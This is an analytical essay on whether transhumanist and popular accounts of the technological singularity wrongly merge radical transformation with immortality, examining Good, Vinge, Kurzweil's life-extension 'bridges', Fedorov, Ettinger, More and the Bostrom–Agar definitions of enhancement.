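# Radical Transformation and Immortality in Transhumanist Accounts of the Singularity

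## The singularity, transhumanism and the charge of conflation

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that older models of human affairs fail. The idea reached a mass audience in February 2011, when the journalist Lev Grossman wrote a cover story about it for Time (2011). Grossman wrote that once machines outthink people, humans might merge with them, use their help to treat old age and prolong life indefinitely, or scan their own minds into computers and live there as software. The machines might also annihilate everybody. According to Grossman, all these theories share a "transformation of our species into something that is no longer recognizable" by the standards of 2011, and this transformation is called the singularity.

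The cover of that issue of Time presented the story as a forecast about immortality, and the contents page lists it as "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". But only two of Grossman's four scenarios involve living on indefinitely, and in the last, nobody is left alive. The year came from a forecast about computing. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist at the centre of the story, had picked 2045 as the date of the singularity because he expected the machine intelligence created in that year to amount to about a billion times all present human intelligence.

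Grossman's article does connect the two. Kurzweil hopes to stay alive until superintelligent machines with advanced nanotechnology can deal with ageing, or until people can move their minds into computers and robots. That is at least the start of an argument. Whether it is a good one depends on what its parts mean, and those parts have separate histories.

### Three ideas under one name

The oldest part is the intelligence explosion. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine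 the last invention that people need ever make. Grossman's quotation ends there, but Good's sentence adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also believed that "the survival of man" depended on building it early. "Man" here most naturally means the species, which can last a very long time even though all its members die.

Whether an explosion would follow depends on how much each improvement helps an AI system find the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of such systems, explained this in simple terms in an interview with the science writer John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Suppose that an improvement of size δ makes an AI system clever enough to find a further improvement of size kδ. The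 gains then add up to δ(1 + k + k² + …). If k stays below 1, the sum settles at δ/(1 − k), so with k = 0.5 the total gain is twice the first. If k stays above 1, each gain exceeds the one before, and the process continues until it meets some limit. At k = 1.1, the fiftieth further improvement is more than a hundred times the size of the first. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* splits the loop into better AI software, better chip technology and greater chip production, none of which involves the human body, and treats an explosion through software alone as possible.

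Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present sense. For a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge saw four ways to get there:

- computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence;
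- large computer networks that do the same together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The first of these leaves human bodies and brains as they are, which is easy to miss after reading Grossman. Vinge calls the event a singularity because our models of the world stop working, and he thinks the cause has to be a mind greater than ours: "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching singularity in the 1950s, but thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman minds, Vinge expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. A cure for ageing that biologists found without superhuman help would presumably be one of those riches.

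Immortality does come up near the end of the essay, where Vinge imagines that our most extravagant hopes come true. In the slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge calls it achievable in that case, "or at least a lifetime as long as we can make the universe survive". Immortality is a hope about how the singularity might go, not part of its definition. Vinge opened by asking whether people could guide events so as to survive them, which would be a strange question if the definition already included survival.

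Kurzweil includes human beings in the process. In questions and answers about his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he first describes machines that match human intelligence and tiny robots that work within human bodies and brains, so that people and their technology merge. He calls this "just the precursor" to the singularity, which comes when machine intelligence redesigns itself so quickly that people without enhancement can no longer follow. Elsewhere Kurzweil makes the merger part of the definition. The blogger Daniel S. Smith, writing for *The Times of Israel*, quotes the 2005 book on human intelligence growing "by a factor of trillions through merger with its nonbiological form". Smith also quotes the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, where the core of the definition is intelligence expanded "millions-fold". All these versions describe a growth in intelligence. Radical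 life extension appears in the questions and answers when the questioner turns to the impact of these developments.

People have long complained that these ideas are confused with one another. On the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools: accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil; the event horizon, which is Vinge's thesis that nobody can see past the arrival of smarter minds; and Good's intelligence explosion. The three support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, extending today's curve of computing power past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the strong event horizon, which rules out such predictions, and the strong intelligence explosion, in which progress would no longer follow that curve. Yudkowsky complained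 about people who mash the three into "Singularity paste". None of the three claims, as Yudkowsky states them, mentions death. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) had gone further and argued that Kurzweil was really defending "the ordinary progress of technology" under the singularity's name. That was a hostile reading, since Kurzweil does describe a runaway cycle of self-redesign, but the two plainly meant different things by the word.

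### Transhumanism and its technologies

The singularity is a prediction, while transhumanism is mainly the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) writes that the biologist Julian Huxley coined the term in 1957, in an essay concerned more with the inner life and "techniques of spiritual development" than with machines. The modern movement took shape in California in the 1980s around space enthusiasts, computer scientists and advocates of cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

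Definitions of transhumanism differ in how they treat radical transformation and immortality. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Max More repeats a 1990 definition in which transhumanists seek to continue the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form and human limitations. It does not mention ageing or death, unless they count among the limitations. *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2014) says the movement wants technologies "to eliminate aging and to greatly enhance human intellectual, physical, and psychological capacities". This definition includes both goals but does not say how they are related. Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who founded cryonics, thought that a single change would bring both. Farman quotes his 1989 description of a historical break that leaves "mortality and humanity on one side - on the other immortality and transhumanity".

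*Human Enhancement* (Moseley and Juengst, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines enhancement as biomedical interventions that improve people beyond what they need to restore or sustain health. On this account no technology is an enhancement in itself, since the same ankle surgery can treat an injured patient or give a healthy cyclist a competitive edge. This makes life extension, meaning any lengthening of human life by medicine or technology, hard to classify. Grossman reported that many believers in the singularity regard old age as an illness like any other. If they are right, a drug that restored a seventy-year-old to the health of a thirty-year-old would be treatment, and would leave the patient well within the normal human range. If ageing is part of normal health, the same drug would be an enhancement.

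Mind uploading is the most drastic of the three. It means copying or moving the organisation of a brain into a computer, which would then run as that mind. Kurzweil imagines billions of robots the size of blood cells scanning the brain from inside its capillaries. Engineers would back up the information and then recreate the brain or run it on faster hardware. Uploading would change what a person is made of and might also remove the usual causes of death, which is one reason it comes up so often in discussions of both the singularity and immortality.

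### What the charge is

Popular accounts of the singularity are charged with conflating two claims, treating them as one so that evidence for the first passes as evidence for the second. The first claim is that radical transformation is coming, meaning change so great that the resulting beings differ from present humans in kind or to a very large degree. The second is that people will become immortal. According to the charge, these accounts support the first claim with reasons such as faster chips, self-improving software and brain implants, then assert the second without separate support.

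The Time headline is the best-known case of this conflation, but there are others. A writer in The New York Review of Books said Kurzweil aimed to make immortality feasible, then dated that event by quoting the sentence in which Kurzweil sets the singularity, a "transformation in human capability", in 2045. A post on Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* did the reverse, taking the headline about immortality as an endorsement of the idea that AI will overtake human intelligence. Critics noticed the step from singularity to immortality at the time. Wesley J. Smith, writing for the Center for Bioethics and Culture, quoted Grossman's definition and observed that "from there", as always in such stories, "we get to human immortality". Kurzweil had been more careful. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) defined the singularity as technological change that ruptures "the fabric of human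 history" and listed "immortal software-based humans" among its implications.

A little probability makes the charge exact. Write T for radical transformation and I for immortality. Then

P(I) = P(I | T) · P(T) + P(I | not T) · P(not T).

Evidence that bears only on transformation (T) changes the probability of immortality (I) in proportion to the gap between P(I | T) and P(I | not T). Suppose, using invented numbers, that immortality has a 20% chance given transformation and a 5% chance without it. If new evidence raises the probability of transformation from 30% to 60%, the probability of immortality rises from 9.5% to 14%. Someone who conflates the two in effect assumes that P(I | T) is 1 and P(I | not T) is 0, and so concludes that the probability of immortality has also risen from 30% to 60%.

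When Horgan asked about the chance of becoming a "superintelligent cyborg", Yudkowsky made the related point that two things together are never more probable than one of them alone, yet added detail makes a story feel more plausible. He cited a 1982 forecasting conference where one group of experts gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a breakdown in diplomatic relations than another group gave to the breakdown alone. Adding "and nobody will die" to an account of the singularity may well make it feel more plausible to readers in the same way.

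The step from T to I may still be correct, but it needs a link, and the size of the gap between the two conditional probabilities depends on what that link is.

### Four possible links

The strongest link between radical transformation and immortality would be one of meaning, where to be radically transformed just is to become immortal. Laboratory results have no bearing on this claim, because it concerns what the terms mean. It fails if someone can describe, without contradiction, a person who never dies but is otherwise like anyone alive today, or a being with a vastly greater mind that dies at eighty. A defender might argue, for instance, that mortality is so central to human life that a person without it is already a different kind of being. This would address only the first case, since it does not show that a being with a vastly greater mind must be immortal.

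*Sufficiency* is the weaker and more common claim that transformation brings immortality. Kurzweil's plan to survive until the machines arrive relies on it. The claim is a prediction, so its truth depends on facts about the world: whether research on ageing chiefly lacks greater intelligence, how long human trials must take however clever their designers, and what people still die of once they stop ageing. A transformed civilisation whose members went on dying would refute the claim, and so would Grossman's fourth scenario if it came about. Timing also matters, because immortality that arrived in 2200 would be too late for anyone who read Time in 2011.

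*Necessity* is the converse claim that nobody can be immortal without radical transformation. Vinge held a version of this, arguing that a mind must grow if it is to live indefinitely. The claim would be true if an unchanged human mind broke down or ran out of possibilities over a long enough life, and false if ordinary people could live indefinitely in well-repaired bodies. Even if it is true, it does not show that radical transformation leads to immortality. It also raises a difficulty, because if the required change is so great that the original person does not survive it, then that person does not become immortal.

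The remaining possibility is a *common cause*, in which a single technology produces both transformation and immortality but neither produces the other, as low pressure brings both a falling barometer and a storm. Uploading is the obvious candidate. On this view, evidence for the technology supports both claims, but a transformation that came about another way, such as Vinge's computers waking up on their own, would not support the claim of immortality at all. One test of the link is whether the technology could deliver one result without the other. A scan might yield a brilliant program that runs for a million years but is not the person who was scanned. Grossman raised this doubt when he asked, "If I can scan my consciousness into a computer, am I still me?" Another test is whether it really is one technology. Kurzweil names three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and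 robotics, and expects each to lengthen human life, with the genetics revolution well under way decades before 2045.

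## What transhumanist writers say about death

People wrote about abolishing death by technical means long before anyone wrote about a singularity. The earliest of them expected an end to death for reasons other than superintelligent machines.

### Fedorov and Ettinger

Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian librarian and philosopher, believed that humanity had one overriding duty, which he called the common task. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)* explains that the task was to physically bring back to life everyone who has ever died, through advances in science and technology. Fedorov was a Christian, but he did not expect God to do this work. The scholar Dobieszewski points to two Russian words that differ by one letter. *Voskresenie* is resurrection, as in the resurrection of Christ, which people cannot imitate. *Voskreshenie* is the raising of someone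 who has died, as with Lazarus, and Fedorov believed Christianity had given people this job.

For Fedorov, raising the dead required a radical transformation of human abilities. People would first have to stop being at the mercy of nature and learn to regulate it, including their own bodies. His aim was almost conservative. *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)*, an encyclopedia article, quotes his hope of restoring the "beauty of incorruption" that the world had before the Fall. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection* reproduces passages in which he describes a union that "does not absorb but exalts each individual", where all people understand themselves as the children of particular dead ancestors. The common task would presumably have failed if the dead came back only to dissolve into one great mind.

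Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, treat Fedorov's work as a theory of where the human species is heading, with resurrection at its centre. But Fedorov gave no date or forecast, since the outcome depended on what people chose to do. Unlike most later writers, he also included the dead. In the publisher's description of Bernstein's *The Future of Immortality*, a study of the Russian movement against death, Fedorov's claim of necessity appears only as a condition: if endless life requires genetic modification or a mind separate from its body, what happens to being human?

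Robert Ettinger came to the subject through science fiction. According to Biostasis, a website on cryonics, he was twelve when he read a 1931 story about a professor whose chilled body orbits the Earth until aliens revive it millions of years later. After a war wound in 1944, he spent several years in an army hospital, where he had time to write a story of his own. In it, a rich man has himself frozen at death and wakes as the same man, with his youth and health restored.

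Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality*, which reached a wide public in 1964, argues that extreme cold can preserve a body for as long as it is kept cold, and that medicine will keep improving. A person frozen today may therefore last until surgeons can repair both the cause of death and the damage from freezing. On the jacket of the 1965 British edition, the publisher wrote that a frozen body has a better chance of revival than "one rotting in the ground". That can be true even if the chance is tiny, and it doesn't show whether the chance is worth the money.

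Ettinger expected the revived to come back improved, but his argument for freezing requires only that they can be repaired. Improvement becomes central in the sequel, *Man Into Superman* (1972). The Cryonics Institute's page for the book says that the frozen are waiting for "revival, repair, rejuvenation, and improvement". The first three would keep a person alive and only the fourth would make anyone a superman, but the same future technology is supposed to supply all four, so survival and enhancement have a common cause here.

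Winston Duke reviewed Ettinger's sequel, *Man Into Superman*, in *Reason*. He found less about cryonics than in the first book and more about the psychological and philosophical adaptations that must accompany strange bodies and enormously long lives. Ettinger borrowed some of the new abilities from animals, such as hibernation, radar and flight, and he imagined people eventually crossing the cosmos as "pure mind". Duke liked the book but rejected literal immortality. He wrote that nothing in philosophy rules out a life of 100,000 years, but that nobody can live forever in a finite universe.

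Journalists soon treated immortality and radical transformation as a single ambition. In *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?*, bheater recalls that New Scientist told readers Ettinger "intends to become an immortal superman". Ettinger encouraged this with his line about a break in history between mortal humans and immortal transhumans. Farman dates the line to 1989, though Netgain Research's *Robert Ettinger* (2023) uses it to describe Ettinger's 1972 book. His hopes for himself were plainer. When the historian Jill Lepore profiled him at 91 in *The Iceman*, he had already frozen his mother and both his wives, and he expected scientists to thaw him within fifty to two hundred years and make him, in her words, "young and strong and tireless".

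### More and the Transhumanist Declaration

Max More led the Extropians, the Californian group that gave transhumanism much of its modern form around 1990. Their statement of principles, which More wrote and revised through the 1990s, called for more intelligence, more wisdom, an indefinite lifespan and the removal of biological and cultural limits. More listed life extension alongside greater intelligence without saying that either would produce the other.

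More's *A Letter to Mother Nature* (1999) separates immortality from transformation more sharply. It is written as a set of amendments to the human constitution. The first rejects "the tyranny of aging and death" and ends, "We will each decide for ourselves how long we shall live." Later amendments deal with the senses, memory and the emotions. A reader could accept the first and reject all the others. The amendments are all justified by the idea that people should not have to live with limits they never chose. This connection is not one of the four links. It makes immortality and transformation two applications of one value, and a person may hold that value while thinking that only one of the two will ever be possible.

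A person can also want immortality but dislike radical transformation. Longevity History's *Life-extensionism as a pursuit of constancy* suggests that advocates of longer life often want to perpetuate a particular personal or social way of life and expect it to change little. For someone like that, radical transformation, like death, would end the way of life they hoped to keep.

The Transhumanist Declaration, which an international group including More first issued in 1998, begins with the prediction that technology will radically change humanity. It then lists features of the human condition that people may be able to redesign: the inevitability of ageing, the limits of human and artificial intellects, unchosen psychology, suffering and confinement to the Earth. A later version has a milder opening and refers to "overcoming aging". In both, ending ageing is one part of a larger change.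 A species with redesigned minds and a colony on Mars would have changed radically even if its members still grew old. Neither version uses the word "immortality" or mentions the singularity.

### Four links in one essay

Kurzweil needs closer reading, because he has asserted all four links, and in 2006 he did so within a few pages.

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He adds that this will alter our ideas of everything from business to death. Two pages later he writes that the singularity will let people overcome the limitations of their bodies and brains and live as long as they want. In brackets he calls this "a subtly different statement from saying we will live forever". A person able to live as long as they want might choose to stop at three hundred, so having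 this ability doesn't mean living forever. In this passage Kurzweil presents the singularity as sufficient for the ability.

Kurzweil did not always keep to his own distinction. The manual he had published shortly before with the physician Terry Grossman was subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, and their next manual repeated the promise in its text.

*Reinventing Humanity*, Kurzweil's 2006 essay in *The Futurist*, opens by describing a world in which people have merged with their machines, illness has gone, factories can produce almost anything on demand, and hunger, poverty and pollution have ended. Kurzweil writes that we will be able to live as long as we choose in this world, and then that "The coming into being of such a world is, in essence, the Singularity." Read strictly, this makes a chosen lifespan part of the definition. A civilisation of vastly greater minds would not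 have reached the Singularity if its people still died at eighty or if it still had pollution.

Kurzweil probably did not mean to make living as long as one chooses part of the definition of the singularity, since he places the threshold, in his own questions and answers on the 2005 book, at the moment when unenhanced people can no longer follow technical progress. Including it would not help anyone who wants to derive immortality from the singularity. Evidence of faster computers would no longer be enough to show that a singularity is coming, because someone would first have to show that people will be able to live that long.

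Later in the essay, Kurzweil claims that the genetics revolution will bring "radical life extension". He cites estimates by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that eliminating half of all medically preventable conditions would raise life expectancy to 150 years, and that preventing 99% of naturally occurring medical problems would raise it above 1,000. Both figures are finite, which fits the 2005 remark in brackets. Kurzweil then predicts that billions of nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, will travel through the bloodstream, destroying pathogens, correcting errors in DNA and removing toxins, so that people "live indefinitely without aging". In the brain, the same kind of machine would connect neurons to artificial intelligence and expand the mind. Life extension and mental transformation are linked here by a common cause, since one technology would produce both. It would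 do so in different organs, however, and the robots that repair arteries could presumably work in a person who refused the ones for the brain.

Near the end of the essay, Kurzweil writes that medicine has wonderful potential, but that people will attain "real human longevity" only when they leave their biological bodies entirely and exist as software, with stored copies. This seems to contradict his earlier promise of indefinite life without ageing. The two claims are consistent if nanobots give agelessness, where the risk of death stops rising with age, and only copies protect against accidents such as a falling tree. Kurzweil does not draw that distinction in the essay, and even for the copies he claims only "a virtual immortality".

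Kurzweil gives a different argument for why transformation is necessary in the questions and answers. Asked whether a life of many hundreds of years would be boring, he agrees that it would bring "a deep ennui" if nothing else about human life changed. But he replies that the nanobots that keep people healthy will also enlarge their minds and experiences. On his account, endless life is worth having only with transformation, which will arrive in time because the same technology brings both. Vinge had a similar worry about endless life.

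Several accounts for general readers treat immortality and the singularity as a single event. In *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, a magazine's introduction to an essay, assistant editor Tucker wrote that people would shed their bodies and become "machine-based, virtually immortal", and called the whole period the singularity. *I Robot*, a newspaper-style profile, describes people living on inside machines "forever and ever, amen", then says that Kurzweil calls this moment the singularity. Kushner, in *When Humans & Machines Merge*, moves from back-up copies of the mind to living forever, and then to 2045. *The Transhuman Singularity*, an essay on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, describes a journey from "the quicksand of mortality" to the singularity, and lists cloned organs and stem-cell therapies among the steps towards "true human immortality".

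### Bridges and dates

Kurzweil's practical plan for living indefinitely is a series of "bridges", each of which keeps a person alive until the next set of treatments arrives, so the plan does not require a cure for ageing today. In the 2005 scheme, bridge one was the programme of diet, exercise, tests and supplements that he had worked out with Grossman. Bridge two was mature biotechnology, including drugs that target ageing processes and treatments that replace old tissues with young cells. Bridge three was nanotechnology together with human-level AI, which would let people live indefinitely.

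A person reaches the second bridge if D₁, the year they would die with the help of the first bridge alone, is later than t₂, the year the second becomes available. The second bridge then moves the year of death to D₂, which has to be later than t₃, the year the third becomes available, and so on. Kurzweil was 57 in 2005. Suppose he would ordinarily have died at 80, in 2028. On his timetable biotechnology, the second bridge, would peak in the 2010s, so he would have had at least eight years to spare. If the second bridge came fifteen years later, in 2035, he would need at least seven extra years from the first bridge to reach it.

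Kurzweil worked hard to prolong his life because, on his account, a person must live long enough to see the transformation. In an article published beside the 2006 essay, Grossman reported that Kurzweil took more than 200 supplement pills a day and could tell his doctor the weight and calories of what he had eaten on any given date for several years before June 1989. Grossman also wrote that his book with Kurzweil was meant to keep readers alive long enough to enjoy life after the singularity.

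Kurzweil (2024), in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how*, an extract from *The Singularity Is Nearer*, predicts that drugs researchers find with the help of AI will extend many lives in the 2020s without curing ageing. He also divides the last stage in two. The third bridge is now medical nanorobots alone, which he says will monitor the blood, do some of the work of failing organs and largely overcome disease and ageing by the end of the 2030s. The fourth is a back-up of the mind, made possible as the digital part of a person's thinking grows and becomes able to model and copy the biological part. Kurzweil expects this to be realistic as the singularity approaches in the mid-2040s.

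He acknowledges difficulties with the fourth bridge. Once many copies of a person exist, destroying them all may be close to impossible. If people can easily delete themselves, others may trick or coerce them into doing so, and if they cannot, they lose control over their most intimate data. Living as long as one chooses therefore requires a secure way to choose to stop. He considers it a philosophical question whether a restored copy would be the person who died, and he leaves it open.

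The same extract dates longevity escape velocity, when medicine adds more than a year to remaining life expectancy each year, to around 2030 "for the most diligent and informed people". By July 2026 the estimate had moved to around 2032. Gefen (2026) reports in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'* that Kurzweil, then 78, does not claim that people will be immortal in any simple sense, since they would still die of accidents, violence, disasters and infections.

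His own timetable therefore puts the escape from death by ageing before the singularity, by about fifteen years on the 2024 date and about thirteen on the 2026 date. The singularity could not then cause that escape, though advancing AI could be a cause of both. The forecast for escape velocity relies on AI systems that search for drugs and simulate trials well before any runaway redesign of machine intelligence. Whether the forecast is plausible is a question for research on ageing and clinical trials.

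In *The Singularity* (2001), Kurzweil said that medicine was adding over a hundred days a year to life expectancy and that "within ten years" it would add more than a year every year. He placed the singularity shortly before the middle of the century. By 2026 his date for escape velocity had slipped by about twenty years, while his date for the singularity had not changed. The comparison is rough, because in 2001 he was speaking of the life expectancy of whole populations and in 2024 of unusually careful individuals. The later target is easier to reach, which makes the delay look worse. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* finds that Kurzweil has hardly changed his expectations in twenty years, which is true of the singularity but not of escape velocity.

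### The charge of wishful thinking

If the reasoning from singularity to immortality is this loose, something else may drive the belief. The philosopher John Gray suggested as much when he reviewed Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books. Gray asks why anyone should devote themselves to a future that would strip away the individuality on which love, courage and ordinary pleasures depend, and suggests that one answer is Kurzweil's belief in a technological form of immortality. Gray traces the idea of a soul trapped in a mortal body to Platonism, Gnosticism and some kinds of Christianity, and the idea of a sudden event that interrupts history to apocalyptic myth. The scientist J. D. Bernal had imagined brains in cylinders, and finally a humanity that turned into light, in 1929.

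In *Reinventing Cockaigne* (2012), named after the medieval land of plenty where nobody works or grows old, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller argued that transhumanist writing relies heavily on old utopian images to persuade readers. Rodríguez González, writing on Nietzsche and transhumanism, finds traces of a "wishful conviction" that people need not reconcile themselves to mortality. Johnson's master's thesis, *Infinite Monkeys* (2022), makes the desire for personal immortality a defining characteristic of transhumanism. That overstates what the movement itself has said, since More's 1990 definition and the Declaration do not mention immortality. The philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, who is sympathetic to transhumanism, has argued that its more exaggerated statements about immortality should not be taken seriously.

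Gray concedes that a religious ancestry does not invalidate an argument. Neither does a motive such as fear of death. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of ending death by 2045 is 20% before any expert offers an opinion. If a disinterested expert would forecast it with probability 0.6 if it were coming and 0.2 if it were not, that expert's forecast triples the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of about 43%. If an expert's fear of death would produce the same forecast either way, the forecast leaves the probability at 20%. Showing that fear drives a forecast therefore removes its value as testimony, but does not show that the forecast is false or answer any other reasons the forecaster gives.

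A wish to escape death might explain why someone believes in a pleasant singularity, but it does not explain belief in the singularity as such, because many believers expect it to go badly. Vinge thought that the human era would end and wondered whether anyone could survive. Yudkowsky has spent much of his career warning about the dangers of advanced AI. A wish to feel at peace with death can also distort judgement as easily as a wish to avoid it. Kurzweil says that people have rationalised death as a good thing because they had no alternative.

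Gray's charge is therefore strongest against his original target, the inference from transformation to personal survival, especially when the predicted date suits the forecaster.

### Do forecasters pick dates within their own lifetimes?

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, described the "Maes-Garreau" law, according to which people predict that favourable technologies will arrive shortly before the end of their own expected lifetimes. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds, and compared each with the year the predictor would turn seventy. By Kelly's account, the years matched. Joel Garreau, a journalist, had noticed a similar pattern among believers in the singularity.

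In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive shortly before their own deaths. They took 95 dated predictions, going back to the 1950s, and measured how far ahead each one lay when it was made. They also estimated when each forecaster could expect to die and compared that year with the predicted date. If the pattern held, the predicted dates would cluster in or just before the year of expected death, and young forecasters would name much more distant dates than old ones. They found no such cluster, and only about a fifth of the predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after. The most common forecast, among experts and non-experts alike, put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. AI Impacts, a research group that later reviewed the evidence, also concluded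 that the pattern probably does not hold for human-level AI.

Those results weaken the idea that fear of death shapes predictions of when AI will arrive. They do not settle whether it shapes predictions of immortality, because Armstrong and Sotala studied predictions of human-level AI, while Maes had looked at predictions of uploading, in which the forecaster has a personal stake. Someone who expects AI in thirty years but thinks it will do nothing for the elderly has no reason to want it to arrive within their own lifetime. A fair test would compare forecasts of life extension and of AI made by the same people. The method is also less useful for short forecasts, since a date five years away falls within almost everyone's lifetime.

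Kurzweil's record allows a crude version of that comparison, with a sample of one. He would be 97 at the singularity in 2045, well beyond the life expectancy of a man who was 57 in 2005, so this date does not fit the law unless he assumes that his own bridges will keep him alive until then. His dates for escape velocity fit better. He would have been about 63 at the date he forecast in 2001, and would be 82 at the date he forecast in 2024 and 84 at the one he forecast in 2026. Each time a date passed or came close, he could still expect to live to the new one. An honest forecaster who kept underestimating the difficulty of biology would leave the same record, so it does not prove a motive. It does give a reason to trust his longevity dates less than his date for the singularity, which has not yet been tested.

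### The authors compared

| Author | Transformation claimed | Life extension claimed | Link asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedorov | People learn to regulate nature and their own bodies | Physical return of all the dead | Necessity, as a duty and not a forecast |
| Ettinger, 1964 | Improvement after revival, not needed for the argument | Revival after freezing, with repair of ageing | None needed |
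| Ettinger, 1972 | New bodily abilities, perhaps "pure mind" | Indefinite life | Common cause, with some necessity |
| More | Greater intelligence, senses and emotional control | A lifespan that each person chooses | One value behind both goals, no causal link |
| Transhumanist Declaration | Redesign of the human condition | An end to inevitable ageing | Ending ageing is one part of the change |
| Kurzweil, 2005–06 | Merger with machines and vastly greater intelligence | Life for as long as people choose | All four, in different passages |
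| Kurzweil, 2024–26 | Minds extended millions-fold by the mid-2040s | Escape velocity around 2030–32, mind back-ups in the 2040s | Common cause (advancing AI) for ageing, sufficiency for back-ups |

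## What counts as radical transformation

In Time, Grossman calls the singularity a "transformation of our species", which could refer to three different events. A species can change across generations, so that descendants differ greatly from their ancestors even though no one changes much within their own lifetime. Living individuals can change, as they would if Kurzweil's nanobots entered adult brains and enlarged the minds there. Or other beings, such as intelligent machines, can replace humans altogether. All three could happen in one history, if parents altered themselves and had altered children, who then built machines that outlasted everybody. But only changes to living individuals might make a person alive at the start immortal.

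### How much change is enough

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, a critic of the more ambitious kinds of enhancement, defines radical enhancement as an improvement that takes people's abilities far beyond anything humans can reach today. His definition appears in *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), which summarises arguments from his book *Humanity's End*. According to Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021), the book uses three people as benchmarks: Albert Einstein for intellect, the sprinter Usain Bolt for athletic ability, and Jeanne Calment (1875–1997) for longevity. Moderate enhancement, which Agar supports, stays within or close to present human limits. An example would be genetic modification that made an ordinary person as fast as today's elite athletes.

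Some cases between the two are debatable. Blackford thinks people could argue about a drug that let someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds, a little faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, but not about technology that let them run like a cheetah. The method makes no difference to Agar. According to a review of his 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, changes made through genes, environment or brain implants all count as radical if the result is far enough beyond the human range.

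Agar also has a test for when people have left the human species. According to Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, Agar defines a species as a set whose members are normally able and willing to reproduce with one another, and he thinks radical enhancement could split humanity into more than one. Under this test, someone could be radically enhanced and still human. A woman with an ordinary mind who stayed healthy for 500 years would be radically enhanced by Agar's definition, because she would have far outlived Calment. She would still belong to the same species as ordinary people if she could have children with them and wanted to. Bronstein adds that a reproductive test may go out of date once most reproduction happens in a dish.

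The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who favours enhancement, prefers the word "posthuman". Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general central capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any present human could attain without new technology. He lists three such capacities:

- healthspan, the capacity to remain fully healthy, active and productive;
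- cognition, which covers memory, reasoning and attention as well as the appreciation of things like music and humour;
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to situations and other people.

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom uses "posthuman" as another name for a radically enhanced human, so he and Agar seem to be discussing the same beings. But they measure long life differently. Agar's benchmark is Calment's lifespan of 122 years. Bostrom measures healthspan, the years a person stays fully healthy, active and productive, and says Calment's was shorter than 122 years because she had clearly lost vigour by the end. He starts from the age of seventy, which some people already reach in good health, and requires a healthspan far beyond that.

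| Person | Radically enhanced, for Agar? | Posthuman, for Bostrom? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully vigorous until 115, then dies quickly | Not by length of life, since Calment lived longer | Probably, with 45 vigorous years after 70 |
| Frail from 80, kept alive until 200 | Yes, if length of life is enough | No |
| Fully vigorous at 300, with an ordinary mind | Yes | Yes |
| Far cleverer than Einstein, dies at 80 | Yes | Yes |

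The last two people have almost nothing in common, yet both definitions put them in the same class.

### Long life as transformation by stipulation

Under Bostrom's definition, a person with a greatly extended healthy life is posthuman even if nothing else about them has changed. He says he is stipulating a meaning for a word that often causes confusion, and that he has some sympathy with replacing it. Such a stipulation can be useful or misleading, but it isn't evidence that a longer life radically transforms a person. If Bostrom had left healthspan out of his definition, a vigorous 300-year-old would count as a human with very good medicine, though her body and mind would be the same.

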